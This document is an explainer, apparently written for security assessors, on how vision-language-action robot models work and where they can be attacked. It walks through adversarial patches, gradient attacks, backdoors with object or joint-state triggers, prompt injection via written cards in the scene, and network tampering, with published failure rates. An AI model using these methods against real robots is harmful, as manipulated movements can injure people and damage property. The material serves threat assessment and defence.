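# The three stages of vision-language-action robot models and where each can be attacked

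## What a vision-language-action model is and what counts as an attack

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models* (Sapkota, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes how older robots usually did this work with separate programs. A perception model produced symbolic labels, and a planner mapped those labels to actions, often through rules that engineers wrote by hand for one domain. A VLA model replaces these programs with one learned mapping from pixels and words to motion.

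Security matters differently here than for a chatbot because a manipulated output is a physical movement. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) observe in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that no content filter can correct such a movement after the fact. They also note that attackers can work through the camera images, the instruction, the robot's readings of its own joints, and the recorded demonstrations used to train the model.

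### The three stages

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the mug in the basket. The mug, the basket and a bowl are on the counter, and a camera films them from above.

The vision stage divides the camera image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The lists contain information about shape, texture and position, but they are not yet connected to what the robot has been asked to do.

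The language-mapping stage makes that connection from the patch lists and the words of the instruction. A small network, the projector, first converts the image features into a form the language model can process. The language model then relates the words "mug" and "basket" to the patches that show each object. It outputs another set of numbers, which represents the request as it applies to this scene. Some models also write out intermediate steps in words.

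The action stage turns those numbers into movement commands that set how far to shift the gripper in each direction, how to rotate it, and how wide to open it. Many models predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements, from a single observation. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, the camera takes a new image, and the cycle starts again. According to *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026), one errand of this kind could take dozens of cycles with RT-2, the first VLA model.

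Written as a formula, the policy (the rule that links what the robot measures to what it does) is:

`a_t = f_action(f_language(f_vision(image), instruction))`

Here `a_t` is the movement command, or chunk of commands, in cycle `t`. `image` is the current camera picture and `instruction` is the text of the request. `f_vision`, `f_language` and `f_action` are the three stages, each a function that takes the output of the one inside its brackets.

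Li and colleagues define the policy more fully than the formula does, as a probability distribution over actions, given the instruction and the history of images and, in many models, proprioception (the robot's measurements of its own joint positions and posture). A model that samples from this distribution can move differently on two runs from the same starting image, so a single failed trial is weak evidence.

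The stages are also functions inside one jointly trained network, so the borders between them are partly the analyst's choice. Li and colleagues treat the instruction as an input to the language backbone. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts the language encoder as part of perception, alongside the image encoder. It also lists systems that encode the picture with a complete vision-language model, so their visual output already depends on the text.

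"Jointly trained" also needs qualifying, because developers often freeze the vision encoder during robot training or adjust it only slightly. In *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), the action stage's training signal does not flow back into the vision-language part, which learns from a separate target. When the robot runs, however, the action stage uses all of the vision-language part's intermediate activations, not just its final output. A disturbance can therefore reach the arm by more routes than the nested brackets suggest, and anyone who reports that an attack "hit the language stage" needs to say where they separate the stages.

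### From RT-2 to the models of late 2026

Google announced RT-2 in July 2023 and coined the term VLA for it. According to Lee, the team started from PaLM-E, a model that produced English commands such as "move the blue block to the left" for a second, smaller model to convert into motion. The team removed the smaller model and trained the large one to output motion directly, as a string of eight numbers, seven of which set the gripper's position, rotation and opening. Human operators produced the training data by steering 13 robots through more than 130,000 tasks over 17 months. RT-2's lack of English commands matters to an assessor because people could read PaLM-E's commands after the model chose an action and before the robot moved.

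OpenVLA followed in 2024 and made a model of this type publicly available. Li and colleagues report that it has 7 billion parameters and was trained on Open X-Embodiment, a pool of about one million demonstrations from 22 types of robot. It uses two image encoders side by side: SigLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, and DINOv2, which learned from pictures without captions and captures finer geometry. Like RT-2, OpenVLA generates movements as discrete tokens, one at a time, so the delay grows with the number of values in each command.

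Physical Intelligence released π0 in the same year with a different kind of action stage. It uses flow matching, a method that turns random numbers into a smooth, continuous sequence of movements in a few passes.

Both lines were still in use in late 2026. *HuGe* (2026), an October study of humanoid control, uses three designs to represent the field: OFT (a revision of OpenVLA that predicts continuous movements in parallel), NVIDIA's GR00T, and π. It also names a second family, world-action models, which build on video prediction and fit the three-stage description less well.

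The leading commercial developers differ considerably in what they disclose. Ai and colleagues describe π0.7, from April 2026, in detail, including the size of its parts. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service in October that also lets customers fine-tune and run the company's latest models on servers it manages, without access to the weights.

Google DeepMind publishes less. In July 2026 it released Gemini Robotics 2, which can control anything from tabletop arms to full-body humanoids, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes*. A smaller version runs on the robot's own computer. Its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), describes the architecture in one sentence, which names the older models it builds on but gives no sizes. On 10 November, *Gemini Robotics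 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the successor to Gemini Robotics 2 as the company's most capable VLA model. The new model runs on cloud servers and only partners have access, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, which relays a report by Ars Technica. Google DeepMind appears not to have published its architecture.

| Model | Vision and language parts | Movement output | Open to outside inspection | Account |
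|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-2 (2023) | PaLI-X or PaLM-E | Discrete tokens | Architecture | Xu and colleagues |
| OpenVLA (2024) | SigLIP and DINOv2 encoders, Llama 2 language model | Discrete tokens | Architecture, code and weights | Xu and colleagues |
| π0 (2024) | SigLIP encoder, Gemma language model | Continuous, by flow matching | Architecture, code and weights | Xu and colleagues |
| π0.7 (April 2026) | Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, 400 million of them in the vision encoder | Continuous, from an 860-million-parameter flow-matching network | Architecture | Ai and colleagues |
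| Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 (July 2026) | Gemma models, version and size undisclosed | Numerical values, method undisclosed | One-sentence outline | Google DeepMind |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 (November 2026) | Undisclosed | Movement commands, method undisclosed | Apparently nothing beyond its role in the wider system | UA.News |

Some of these systems now use readable text again. Gemini Robotics 2.5 works with a separate reasoning model that plans from the instruction and the camera video. Google DeepMind's (2026) model card for the July version of that reasoning model lists text as its only output. π0.7 can take short subtask instructions from a higher-level policy and pictures of the desired near future from an image-generating model. The "VLA model" a buyer knows may therefore be several models working together, and a change to the output of any of them can affect how the arm moves.

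### What counts as an attack

An attack is a deliberate change to something the system relies on, made to alter what the robot does. The record of a failed trial seldom shows whether an attack took place. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, discuss a hypothetical gripper that closes on a cup without securing it. This could happen because of an out-of-date position estimate, an unsuitable grasp, or moving too late. An attack, such as an adversarial sticker on the counter, could leave the same record.

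To demonstrate an attack, testers therefore need a control in which the same robot does the same task with a change of the same size that wasn't designed to make it fail, such as random noise or an ordinary printed picture. If the robot fails just as often in the control, the testers have shown only that it is fragile. That is useful to know, but the failure is accidental and may need quite a different fix.

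Li and colleagues divide attacks by when they happen. Training-time attacks corrupt the data or the weights before the robot is deployed, while inference-time attacks alter the inputs the trained model receives as it runs.

The main training-time threat is the backdoor, a behaviour that an attacker plants through the model's training or weights and that stays hidden until a trigger appears. The trigger might be an object on the table or, as Li and colleagues note, a particular state of the robot's joints. A robot with a well-made backdoor performs normally on ordinary tests, so a good score doesn't mean the robot has no backdoor.

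The perturbation budget, the limit on how much the attacker may change, is the first thing to check about an inference-time attack on images. The most common budget limits the change in each pixel value to a fixed amount, written ε. A person would struggle to tell the altered image from the original when ε is small, but a large ε visibly damages the image and makes a failure much less surprising. These changes usually cover the whole image, so the attacker needs access to the camera feed itself.

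In an adversarial patch attack, the attacker may change the pixels inside one region of the image as much as they like but must leave the rest alone. Since a patch can be printed on paper, the attacker may need only a way to put it in front of the camera.

The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the size of the change. In a white-box attack the attacker has full access to the model, including its weights. Anyone can get this access to OpenVLA and π0 by downloading them. In a black-box attack the attacker can only supply inputs and observe outputs, as a customer of a hosted service might. In a transfer attack the attacker develops the attack on one model and uses it on another.

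Closed weights thus only partly protect a model from attack. Many robots run a privately fine-tuned copy of a public model, and several of the models in the table use encoders or language models from the same families. These shared parts make it plausible that an attack built on one model will transfer to another, but only a test on the second model can show that it does.

White-box attacks on images mostly use gradients, which measure how the model's error changes when each pixel changes slightly. In the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the attacker computes the gradient once, then shifts every pixel by the full budget ε in whichever direction increases the error.

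Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the move in smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If a step takes the picture outside the budget, the attacker replaces it with the nearest picture within the budget.

PGD is usually a stronger test than FGSM, whose single large step can overshoot, so robustness to FGSM alone is weak evidence. When the error is measured on the robot's final movement, the gradient passes backwards through the action, language-mapping and vision stages to the pixels. The resulting image exploits whatever weakness the three stages have in combination, so a successful attack is not enough to identify which stage was at fault.

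### Simulators and success rates

Most published attacks run in simulation, where trials are cheap and can't damage equipment. LIBERO is a collection of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. Its usual test suites vary the layout of the scene, the objects or the goal, and another suite contains longer, multi-step tasks. SimplerEnv recreates the real test set-ups of two robots, one from Google and a small arm named WidowX, so that developers can estimate how a model trained on real recordings would perform on the real robot. Neither simulator was built for security testing, so researchers add the attack themselves, often by pasting a patch into the rendered image. A patch added this way isn't affected by the glare, creases and odd angles that a printed one would meet.

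The basic measure is the success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completes its task. A lower success rate under attack means more damage. Many papers instead report an attack success rate, where higher means more damage. Some count every failed trial. Others count only failures in trials the robot would have completed without interference, or only trials in which it did the specific wrong thing the attacker wanted, such as dropping the mug in the bin.

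These figures are hard to interpret without the clean success rate, which is the success rate with no attack present. Suppose two robots each fail 60 of 100 trials under the same attack. The attack success rate is 60% for both if every failure counts as a success for the attack. But if the first robot completes 95 of 100 trials without the attack and the second completes only 45, the attack lowers the first robot's success rate by 55 percentage points and the second's by 5.

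Clean success rates, measured without an attack, vary widely in practice. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 shows success on one newly introduced robot rising from 6.7% to 53.3% as the amount of training data grew, and on another from 24.4% to 75.6%. Even at 53.3%, the first robot failed nearly half its trials without being attacked. UA.News reports a 96% success rate for humanoids that assembled car components in Mercedes-Benz factories with Gemini Robotics 2.5.

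A success rate is also less certain when it comes from fewer trials. If a robot completes 400 of 500 simulated trials, its true success rate is probably within about 3.5 percentage points of 80%. If it completes 8 of 10 trials on real hardware, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 44% to 97%, and a drop to 6 of 10 under attack could easily be due to chance.

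## Map the data path and mark where an attacker can enter

To find where an attacker could enter, an assessor first needs to list everything that passes between the camera, the user and the motors. OpenVLA is a good model to start with because Li and colleagues found that most published attacks and defences for VLA models use it as their main target. π0 handles the last part of the path quite differently, so it needs a separate map.

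### One image and one instruction through OpenVLA

In the kitchen robot example, the instruction is to put the mug in the basket. OpenVLA takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so software usually has to shrink the camera picture first. *OpenVLA* (2024) reports that using 384 by 384 pixels instead tripled the training time and made no difference to performance.

OpenVLA sends the image to two encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a later paper on a modified version of the model, reports that each encoder turns the image into 256 lists of numbers, one per patch. The patches form a 16 by 16 grid, and each is 14 pixels wide. OpenVLA joins the two lists for each patch end to end, so the language model still receives 256 lists, each longer than before.

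The encoders together have about 600 million parameters. Many developers freeze this part of the model, but OpenVLA found that retraining it was crucial. A slightly smaller version of the model, adapted to a new robot arm, completed 47.0% of 33 trials with the encoder frozen and 69.7% with all the weights retrained. OpenVLA's encoders therefore no longer match the public SigLIP and DINOv2 they started from, so an attack developed on the public versions is a transfer attack.

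The patches then pass through the projector to the language model, Llama 2. *OpenVLA* describes the projector as having two layers, while *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* says it has three. Anyone can check the public code to see which is correct, and an assessor should map a system from its code wherever possible.

Software splits the instruction into tokens and combines them with the converted image patches in one sequence, which Llama 2 processes. The format doesn't give the user's words more authority than the contents of the picture, so any difference in how the model treats them comes only from its training.

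The model then generates seven action values, one token at a time: three for the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for its opening. Each value can depend on the ones before it, so an error in the first may affect the rest.

### How large is an error of one bin?

A language model outputs tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the developers had to turn continuous movements into a limited set of options. For each of the seven values, they divided the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles in the training data into 256 equal bins. Llama 2's vocabulary had only 100 spare entries, so they overwrote its 256 least-used tokens with the bin numbers.

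Suppose the gripper can move up to 2 cm left or right in each step. Dividing that 4 cm range into 256 bins makes each bin about 0.16 mm wide. An attack that shifts the output by one bin puts the gripper 0.16 mm off target, which makes no difference when it is picking up a mug. A shift of 128 bins puts it 2 cm off target, enough to miss the handle.

Errors can also add up, because each command is relative to the gripper's current position. At five steps a second, an error of 2 cm per step in the same direction would carry the gripper 10 cm off course in one second. The model receives a new image before each step and may correct some of the drift, unless the attack affects the new image too.

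The share of changed tokens is a poor measure of damage. An attack that shifts all seven values by one bin changes every token but does no harm, while one that shifts a single value by 128 bins can ruin the grasp. The standard training objective doesn't reflect the size of these errors either, because it depends only on how much probability the model gives the correct bin. An assessor should ask for errors in millimetres and degrees.

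In the example, the bins limit each step to 2 cm in either direction, whatever tokens the model outputs. But the software that converts bin numbers back into centimetres uses a stored range for each axis, and someone who doubled those ranges would double every movement without changing the model's weights. The stored ranges therefore belong on the map alongside the weights.

### Where the model runs, and how fast

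OpenVLA needs about 15 GB of graphics memory, more than many robots have, so its developers supply a program that runs the model on a separate computer and streams its actions to the robot. The robot then sends camera images and receives movement commands over a network, and an attacker on that network could alter either.

Delay alone may do damage. When the developers compressed the weights to 8-bit precision, the model's success rate on real-robot tasks fell from 71.3% to 58.1%, over 80 trials each, though its token accuracy on recorded data barely changed. They attribute the drop to the slower speed. On their hardware the compressed model ran at 1.2 steps a second, while the robot's controller was designed for five. The drop in success rate is just under two standard errors, so the evidence is only suggestive. It is still a reason to record who can slow the connection as well as who can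 alter the data passing over it.

Many larger systems will likely continue to run their models on servers. In *Characterizing VLA Models*, Vishwanathan, Subramanian and Raghunathan (2026) ran MolmoAct-7B, a VLA model that reasons before it acts, on two generations of computer built for robots. Control at ten steps a second allows a tenth of a second per step, but each step took 200 to 300 times that long. They note that Gemini Robotics 1.5 avoids this problem by running its capable models on powerful servers and leaving only simple control loops on the robot.

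### Regression, and an instruction that reaches the vision stage

A model can also produce movements without decoding tokens. In *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, the revised OpenVLA replaces Llama 2's output layer with a small four-layer network. This network uses regression, which means it predicts continuous numbers directly instead of choosing among bins.

Regression is fast, but it tends to work poorly when several movements would succeed. If the demonstrations approach the mug from the left as often as from the right, a network that outputs a single estimate may output a movement between the two. Li and colleagues note that methods that refine a movement from random noise represent these alternatives more accurately.

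One variant of the revised model also feeds the instruction into the vision stage. It averages the numbers that represent the instruction's words and uses the result to adjust the image features inside both encoders, so a changed instruction can alter the vision stage's output even when the picture stays the same. An assessor who assumed that text enters only at the language-mapping stage would trace the change to the wrong component.

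### What π0 does differently

π0 receives more inputs than OpenVLA, which uses a single image and no proprioception. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, describe an observation made up of two or three camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles. On most of their robots some of the cameras are mounted on the wrists. A sticker on the mug that looks tiny from above could fill much of a wrist camera's view as the gripper closes in, so the map needs a separate entry for each camera.

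The images and words go to PaliGemma, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. The joint angles go to the action expert, a network with 300 million parameters. The two are separate sets of weights inside one transformer (the type of network used in most language models). They exchange information only in its attention layers, where each item in the sequence can draw on others.

Black and colleagues restrict this exchange so that the movement can draw on the images, the instruction and the joint angles, but the images and instruction can't draw on the joint angles or the movement. A false joint reading therefore can't change how π0 relates the word "mug" to the picture in that cycle. It directly affects only the movement, which in turn affects what the cameras record next.

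The action expert's flow matching takes ten steps to get from random numbers to the finished movements. Each step follows this rule:

`A_new = A + 0.1 × v(A, observation)`

Here `A` is the current draft of the movements, and `v` is the direction in which the network predicts the draft should change. The developers train the network by mixing recorded movements with random noise in varying proportions and teaching it the direction from the noise to the recorded movement.

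Suppose a single value starts at a random −1.0 and the correct movement is 0.5. The ideal direction is 1.5 throughout, so each of the ten steps adds 0.15. If an attack adds 0.2 to the predicted direction at every step and nothing corrects it, the value ends at 0.7. The same addition at only one step would shift the result by 0.02.

An altered image can influence all ten steps, because π0 processes the observation once and reuses the result each time. Unlike OpenVLA's bins, the output of the action expert's final layer has no fixed upper or lower limit. Any cap on how far or fast the arm moves has to come from other software or the robot's controller, and the assessor should find out which.

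### Half a second without looking

OpenVLA predicts one movement per image. π0 predicts an action chunk of 50 movements and carries out part of it before using a new image. Black and colleagues ran their slower arms at 20 movements a second, and π0 made a new prediction after every 16 movements, or every 0.8 seconds. Their other robots made 50 movements a second, with a new prediction after every 25, or every 0.5 seconds.

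During that time the robot doesn't respond to what its cameras see. If someone moves the mug just after π0 has used an image, the arm continues towards the old position. This helps an attacker, because one altered image can determine 25 movements. But an attacker who shows something to the camera only briefly may miss the moment when π0 uses an image.

The computer was fast enough for a shorter interval. With three cameras and a consumer graphics card, one prediction took 73 milliseconds, or 86 when the images travelled over Wi-Fi to a separate computer, as they did for the mobile robot. An operator could therefore have the model process new images more often, but would need to test whether the arm still moves as well. When the developers tried blending overlapping chunks, performance got worse.

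These differences limit how far results from OpenVLA apply to other models. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) describes recent VLA models as mostly built on vision-language models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. They often produce movements by flow matching or by diffusion, which also starts from noise, though some still use tokens. OpenVLA is at the top of the size range and uses tokens. π0 may well be open to a counterpart of a published attack on OpenVLA's vision stage, but it has no direct equivalent of an attack that depends on switching from one bin to another.

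### Classify an attack by where it enters

Once the map is complete, the assessor needs a consistent way to place attacks on it. Names such as "backdoor" or "prompt injection" (text that a system wrongly treats as an instruction) are not enough to place an attack, because an attacker can use the same technique at several points. Injected text, for example, might come from the user, a screen in the room, a stored document or another robot.

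Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, propose to classify each attack by the first trust boundary it breaks. A trust boundary is a point where one part of the system accepts information from another and acts on it. Their survey records an attack as four separate items:

`attack = (entry point, mechanism, propagation, effect)`

The mechanism is the technique the attacker uses. Propagation is the series of components the change passes through, and the effect is what goes wrong. A false instruction, a printed patch and a corrupted training file can all have the same effect, such as making a robot drop a mug, but each calls for a different repair.

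Three attacks on the kitchen robot are easy to confuse, because all of them involve an object on the counter:

| What is on the counter | Entry point | Mechanism | Propagation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A card that says to use the bin | Writing in the scene | Prompt injection | The model reads the card correctly, then changes the target | The mug goes in the bin |
| A printed pattern next to the mug | Camera image | Adversarial patch | Misleading image features lead to the wrong movement | The gripper closes on air |
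| A blue cup that activates planted behaviour | Training data or weights | Backdoor | The behaviour stays hidden until the cup is in view | The gripper opens early |

In the card example, the camera and the vision stage work correctly. The system fails because it lets writing in the scene override the user's instructions. Liu and colleagues point out that a filter for malicious text is therefore not enough, since "use the bin" is an innocent sentence. The system needs to track where information came from and what that source is allowed to change.

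To defend against the printed pattern, the developers need a vision stage that handles unusual images better. The difference between this case and the card is less clear than the survey suggests, though. The survey describes a patch as corrupting the raw observation, but a camera photographs a printed pattern just as faithfully as a printed sentence. It is more practical to distinguish the attacks by whether they depend on what the print means. If the card still works after someone rewords it and changes the typeface, the attack probably depends on its meaning.

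The survey classifies the blue cup case as a training attack because the attacker entered during training, and it records the cup separately as the trigger. The case resembles a patch attack because the failure appears and disappears with an object. Removing the cup stops the failure but doesn't repair the model. To help distinguish the two, a tester could try the same cup on a copy of the model from before the suspect training. If that copy doesn't fail, the training becomes the more likely cause, although a patch designed for one copy may also fail on another.

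### Where the rule needs care

For mixed cases, Liu and colleagues supply twelve yes-or-no questions. The assessor asks them in order, and the first "yes" that identifies a direct point of attack gives the entry point. The first question is whether the attacker corrupted the training or the model files. The rest cover the user's instruction, the other inputs, the plan and the action values, in that order.

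The questions about the network come tenth, so an assessor can misclassify a network attack before reaching them. If an attacker on the café's Wi-Fi changes π0's action values on their way to the robot, the answer to the ninth question, whether the attacker directly modified those values, is yes. The assessor then records an attack on the action interface, although the network was the first boundary to fail. The fifth question leads to the same kind of mistake if the attacker changes the camera images instead. It is safer to ask about the network and the server immediately after the questions about training.

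The same problem affects published attacks that need access to the camera feed, such as small changes to every pixel. The survey's rules place such an attack at the camera image, but in a real building the attacker would first have to break into the camera, the network or the server. The assessor should record that break-in as the entry point and the pixel changes as the mechanism.

### A map to fill in

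The table below presents the survey's twelve attack surfaces as a form that an assessor can complete. The last column uses an example café whose robot uses a version of π0 that a contractor fine-tuned. The model runs on a server in the office, and the robot connects to it over Wi-Fi. For a real robot, the assessor would replace these entries with its own roles and names.

| Entry point | Stage it reaches first | Access the attacker needs | Who has that access in the café |
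|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, weights and add-on files | Any of the three | A way to contribute recordings or supply a model file | Contributors to public datasets, the contractor, the download host |
| User's instruction | Language-mapping | The app or microphone that accepts tasks | Staff, and anyone within earshot if the robot takes spoken orders |
| Memory, stored documents and tool results | Language-mapping | Permission to write to the stored text | Nobody, unless the café adds a planner that uses them |
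| Writing in the scene | Vision, which reads it correctly | A place in view of a camera | Staff, customers, delivery drivers |
| Camera image | Vision | A place in view for a patch or a light, or control of the camera itself | The same people, plus whoever maintains the cameras |
| Joint readings and other robot state | Action | The joint sensors or the software that reports their values | Maintenance technicians |
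| Internal reasoning | Language-mapping | The running model's memory | The server's administrator |
| Task plan | Language-mapping | The output of any planner that sends π0 its subtasks | The planner's supplier, the server's administrator |
| Action values | Action | The decoder's output or the software that converts it to movements | The contractor, the server's administrator |
| Network and connecting software | Depends on the message | The Wi-Fi, a password or a remote-access account | Anyone with the Wi-Fi password, the contractor |
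| Other robots | Language-mapping | Control of a robot whose messages this one accepts | Nobody, since there is only one robot |
| Motor control and stopping | After the action stage | The robot's controller or its stop button | Technicians, and anyone who can reach the button |

Some rows don't apply to every model. The original OpenVLA has no input for joint readings, so false readings can't reach it. A model that writes out its reasoning as text exposes an intermediate step that π0 doesn't have. The assessor should mark rows that don't apply as not applicable instead of deleting them, because a software update may make them apply.

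The first row usually covers more people than the operator expects. OpenVLA's developers used 970,000 recordings from a pool that then held more than 70 datasets and over 2 million recordings. The SigLIP, DINOv2 and Llama 2 developers didn't disclose the details of their training data, so outsiders can't trace the data path all the way back.

A contractor may also deliver a small add-on file instead of a full set of weights. In *OpenVLA*, a method called LoRA trained 1.4% as many parameters as full retraining and performed about as well, with a success rate of 68.2% compared with 69.7% for full retraining. The add-on needs the same checks as the base model because, as Li and colleagues note, corrupted training data can plant a backdoor through LoRA too.

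### What researchers have tested

Liu and colleagues collected 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences, up to 15 August 2026. The records cover robots that use any kind of large pretrained model, and 25 of the attack records concern VLA models. Camera images and other raw sensor signals appear in 29 of the 58 attack records. The action interface, where a model's output becomes an executable command, also appears in 29.

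A record in the survey can have several labels, because the labels cover components the attack passes through as well as its entry point. The figure of 29 is therefore the number of attacks that involve the action interface, and the two figures don't show that attackers entered there as often as through the camera. In the survey's full list, all 29 records have at least one other label. Ten have the label for training data and model files, which is their entry point under the survey's own rule.

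Defences are even more concentrated at the action interface, which appears in 46 of the 61 records, compared with 20 for camera images. The authors attribute this to an engineering preference for a final barrier just before the robot moves. Such a barrier can detect movements that look dangerous, but it may miss a safe-looking movement that puts the mug in the wrong place because someone falsified the robot's information.

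Only 4 attack records involve robot state, which includes joint readings. Just one of those concerns a VLA model, and it describes a backdoor triggered by a particular joint position. None of the collection's studies labelled as attacks, therefore, feeds false joint readings to an otherwise untampered VLA model. This leaves the assessor with little published evidence for that row of the map. Because π0 and many later models use joint readings, the assessor may need to commission a test.

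The network and its connecting software appear in 6 attack records and 2 defence records. Memory and stored documents appear in 2 attack records and 2 defence records. Some of the network studies don't involve an AI model. They show weaknesses in ROS 2, software that many robots use to pass messages between programs, and those weaknesses remain whichever model the robot runs.

Liu and colleagues warn that the number of papers measures research attention, not risk. They attribute part of the interest in cameras and action interfaces to the popularity of VLA models and to how easily researchers can build measurable tests for them. In the café, for example, a shared Wi-Fi password could pose a greater risk than any attack in the 29 camera studies. The labels also involve judgement, particularly for models that combine perception and action in one network.

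The survey also lists each study's test setting. Of the 25 studies on VLA models, 8 used both a simulator and a real robot, another 5 are listed with physical or real-world tests of some kind, and the remaining 12 are listed with no physical test. Even the studies with real robots were experiments in which the researchers chose the task and the scene.

The collection contains research papers, not incident reports, so it can't show whether anyone has attacked a VLA robot in ordinary use, or how often. The assessor has to estimate the likelihood of an attack at a particular site from who has access there and the operator's records of failures.

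## Test the vision stage

On the café's map, anyone who can leave an object on the counter can alter the camera image. A tester finds out what such a person could make the robot do by changing what the camera records and counting how often the robot still completes its task. The kind of change determines which real attackers the result applies to.

### Choose what to change

The easiest tests change the whole image. *Manipulation Facing Threats* (2024) blurs the image, adds random noise, or sets the brightness anywhere from black to twice its normal level. These changes aren't optimised against the model, so a robot that fails under them has a reliability problem that a dirty lens or poor light could also expose. Testers can instead use a method such as PGD to optimise a small change to every pixel. This measures how sensitive the whole model is, but it only represents an attacker who already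 controls the camera feed.

Testers usually start by pasting an adversarial patch into the image digitally. If the model then fails, the patch works on digital input, but testers still have to place a printed copy in front of the real camera to learn whether it works physically.

A textured object has the pattern all over its surface, so part of the pattern stays visible when the object or the camera turns. But the attacker has to supply the object or get hold of it, and the tester has to make a physical copy.

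Attackers can also interfere with the camera. *Phantom Menace*, a 2026 paper by Lu, Chen and colleagues, covers six attacks on cameras. Its methods include light projection and laser interference, according to Wang, Xu and Li (2026) in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*. Such results depend on the lens and sensor as well as the model, so they may not hold for a robot with the same weights and a different camera. A filter or a better camera may fix the problem without any change to the model. A tester who works only in a simulator has to rely on someone's description of how the sensor responds to a laser.

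### Three goals for a patch

Most of the published evidence concerns patches. In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) used white-box access to OpenVLA to optimise patches for three goals.

Their untargeted action discrepancy attack (UADA) pushes each chosen movement value as far as possible from the correct one. In the kitchen example, the gripper can move up to 2 cm left or right in each step. If the correct movement is 1 cm right, the farthest permitted value is 2 cm left, and the optimiser adjusts the patch until the prediction shifts that way. The attack accounts for the size of the error because a shift of one bin does no harm, as in the OpenVLA example.

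The untargeted position-aware attack (UPA) disturbs the robot's path. It treats the three position values as a single movement through space. The optimiser searches for a patch that turns this movement away from the correct direction and increases its distance from the correct movement.

The targeted manipulation attack (TMA) steers the model towards a value the attacker chooses. In the main tests that value was zero, so a patch aimed at sideways movement would ideally stop the gripper from moving sideways.

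For comparison, the team adapted an image-classification attack, which they call UMA. It only makes the correct bin less likely, regardless of how close the replacement bin is to it.

They measure the effect on movement with the normalised action discrepancy (NAD):

`NAD = (1/n) × Σ ( |a_i − c_i| / d_i )`

Here `n` is the number of movement values under attack, `a_i` is the value the model outputs with the patch in view, and `c_i` is the correct value. `d_i` is the distance from the correct value to the farther end of its permitted range. Suppose the correct movement is again 1 cm right, so `d_i` is 3 cm. If the model outputs 0.5 cm left, the error is 1.5 cm and the NAD is 50%. A NAD of 100% would mean the largest possible error on every value.

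### What the patches did in simulation

Wang, Han and colleagues tested four versions of OpenVLA, each trained on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks: Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. Each group has ten tasks, and they ran each task 50 times, for 2,000 trials per patch. The patch covered 5% of the image. They report failure rates, the share of trials in which the robot didn't complete its task.

The average failure rate was 23.5% with no patch and 28.3% with a patch of random noise. With a UADA patch aimed at the three position values, the robot failed every trial in all four groups of tasks. The team made that patch using only the Long tasks and the model trained on them, so it also worked on three other models and three other groups of tasks.

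Larger movement errors didn't always lead to more failures. The UADA patch had a 100% failure rate with a NAD of 17.9%, meaning that the average error was less than a fifth of the maximum. UPA had a higher NAD than UMA (14.5% against 11.4%) but caused fewer failures (89.7% against 99.5%). The average doesn't show whether the errors point the same way from step to step, and a small steady bias may do more harm than larger errors that partly cancel out. The team also appears to have measured NAD on recorded data, not during the trials.

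The TMA results show why a failure rate is a poor measure of control. When the patch held one of the gripper's rotations at zero, the average failure rate was 67.6%, compared with 99.5% when it held one of the position values at zero. According to the paper, picking up a bowl doesn't require that rotation, so the robot could still succeed even if the patch worked exactly as intended. The supplementary material also gives the average distance between the movement and the target, which was between 0.05 and 0.13 for four targets between −1 and 1. An assessor who wants to know whether someone could steer the robot needs this distance as well as the failure rate.

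The columns headed "Physical" are easy to misread. The team made those patches from BridgeData V2, a collection of 60,096 recordings of real robots, but tested them in the LIBERO simulator too. The UADA patch for three position values again caused 100% failure.

Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) re-ran this last attack in *VLA-Hijack* and got much lower failure rates. Their UADA patch from real-robot data caused failure rates of 28% to 49% on the four OpenVLA models, hardly more than the 25% to 49% with random noise. They seem to have optimised the patch for a quarter as many steps as Wang, Han and colleagues did, and they may have placed it differently. An assessor who relies on a published 100% failure rate should ask for the patch and its exact position, then repeat the test.

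### The result on a real arm

Wang, Han and colleagues ran the real-world test with a UR10e arm and one fixed webcam. They report that the UADA patch succeeded in just over 43% of 100 trials. If the trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 33% to 53%.

The paper describes three tasks, but its supplement lists four, including putting a carrot on a plate and turning a pot upright. According to the supplement, the team considered only tasks the model could do without the patch and excluded failure cases. It isn't clear whether they excluded whole tasks or single trials. Screening out earlier failures doesn't reduce the failure rate without the patch to zero, because a robot that normally succeeds 80% of the time would still fail about one in five repeats.

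They report no trials with a random patch on the real arm, so the optimised pattern may not have caused some of the failures. There is clearer evidence that UPA works on a physical robot. Wang, Xu and Li found that an OpenVLA robot's successes fell from 19 of 20 trials to 5 of 20 with a UPA patch.

### Why one patch can work on many tasks

A patch that made the mug hard to recognise would have no effect when the robot has to pick up a bowl. But the robot's own arm is in view during almost every task. OpenVLA receives no joint readings, so the camera image is its only information about where the arm is.

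Wang, Han and colleagues noticed that some of their patches closely resembled the joints of a robotic arm, although they had optimised the patches only to cause errors in movement. They suspected that the models had learned from too few robots, filmed from too narrow a range of angles.

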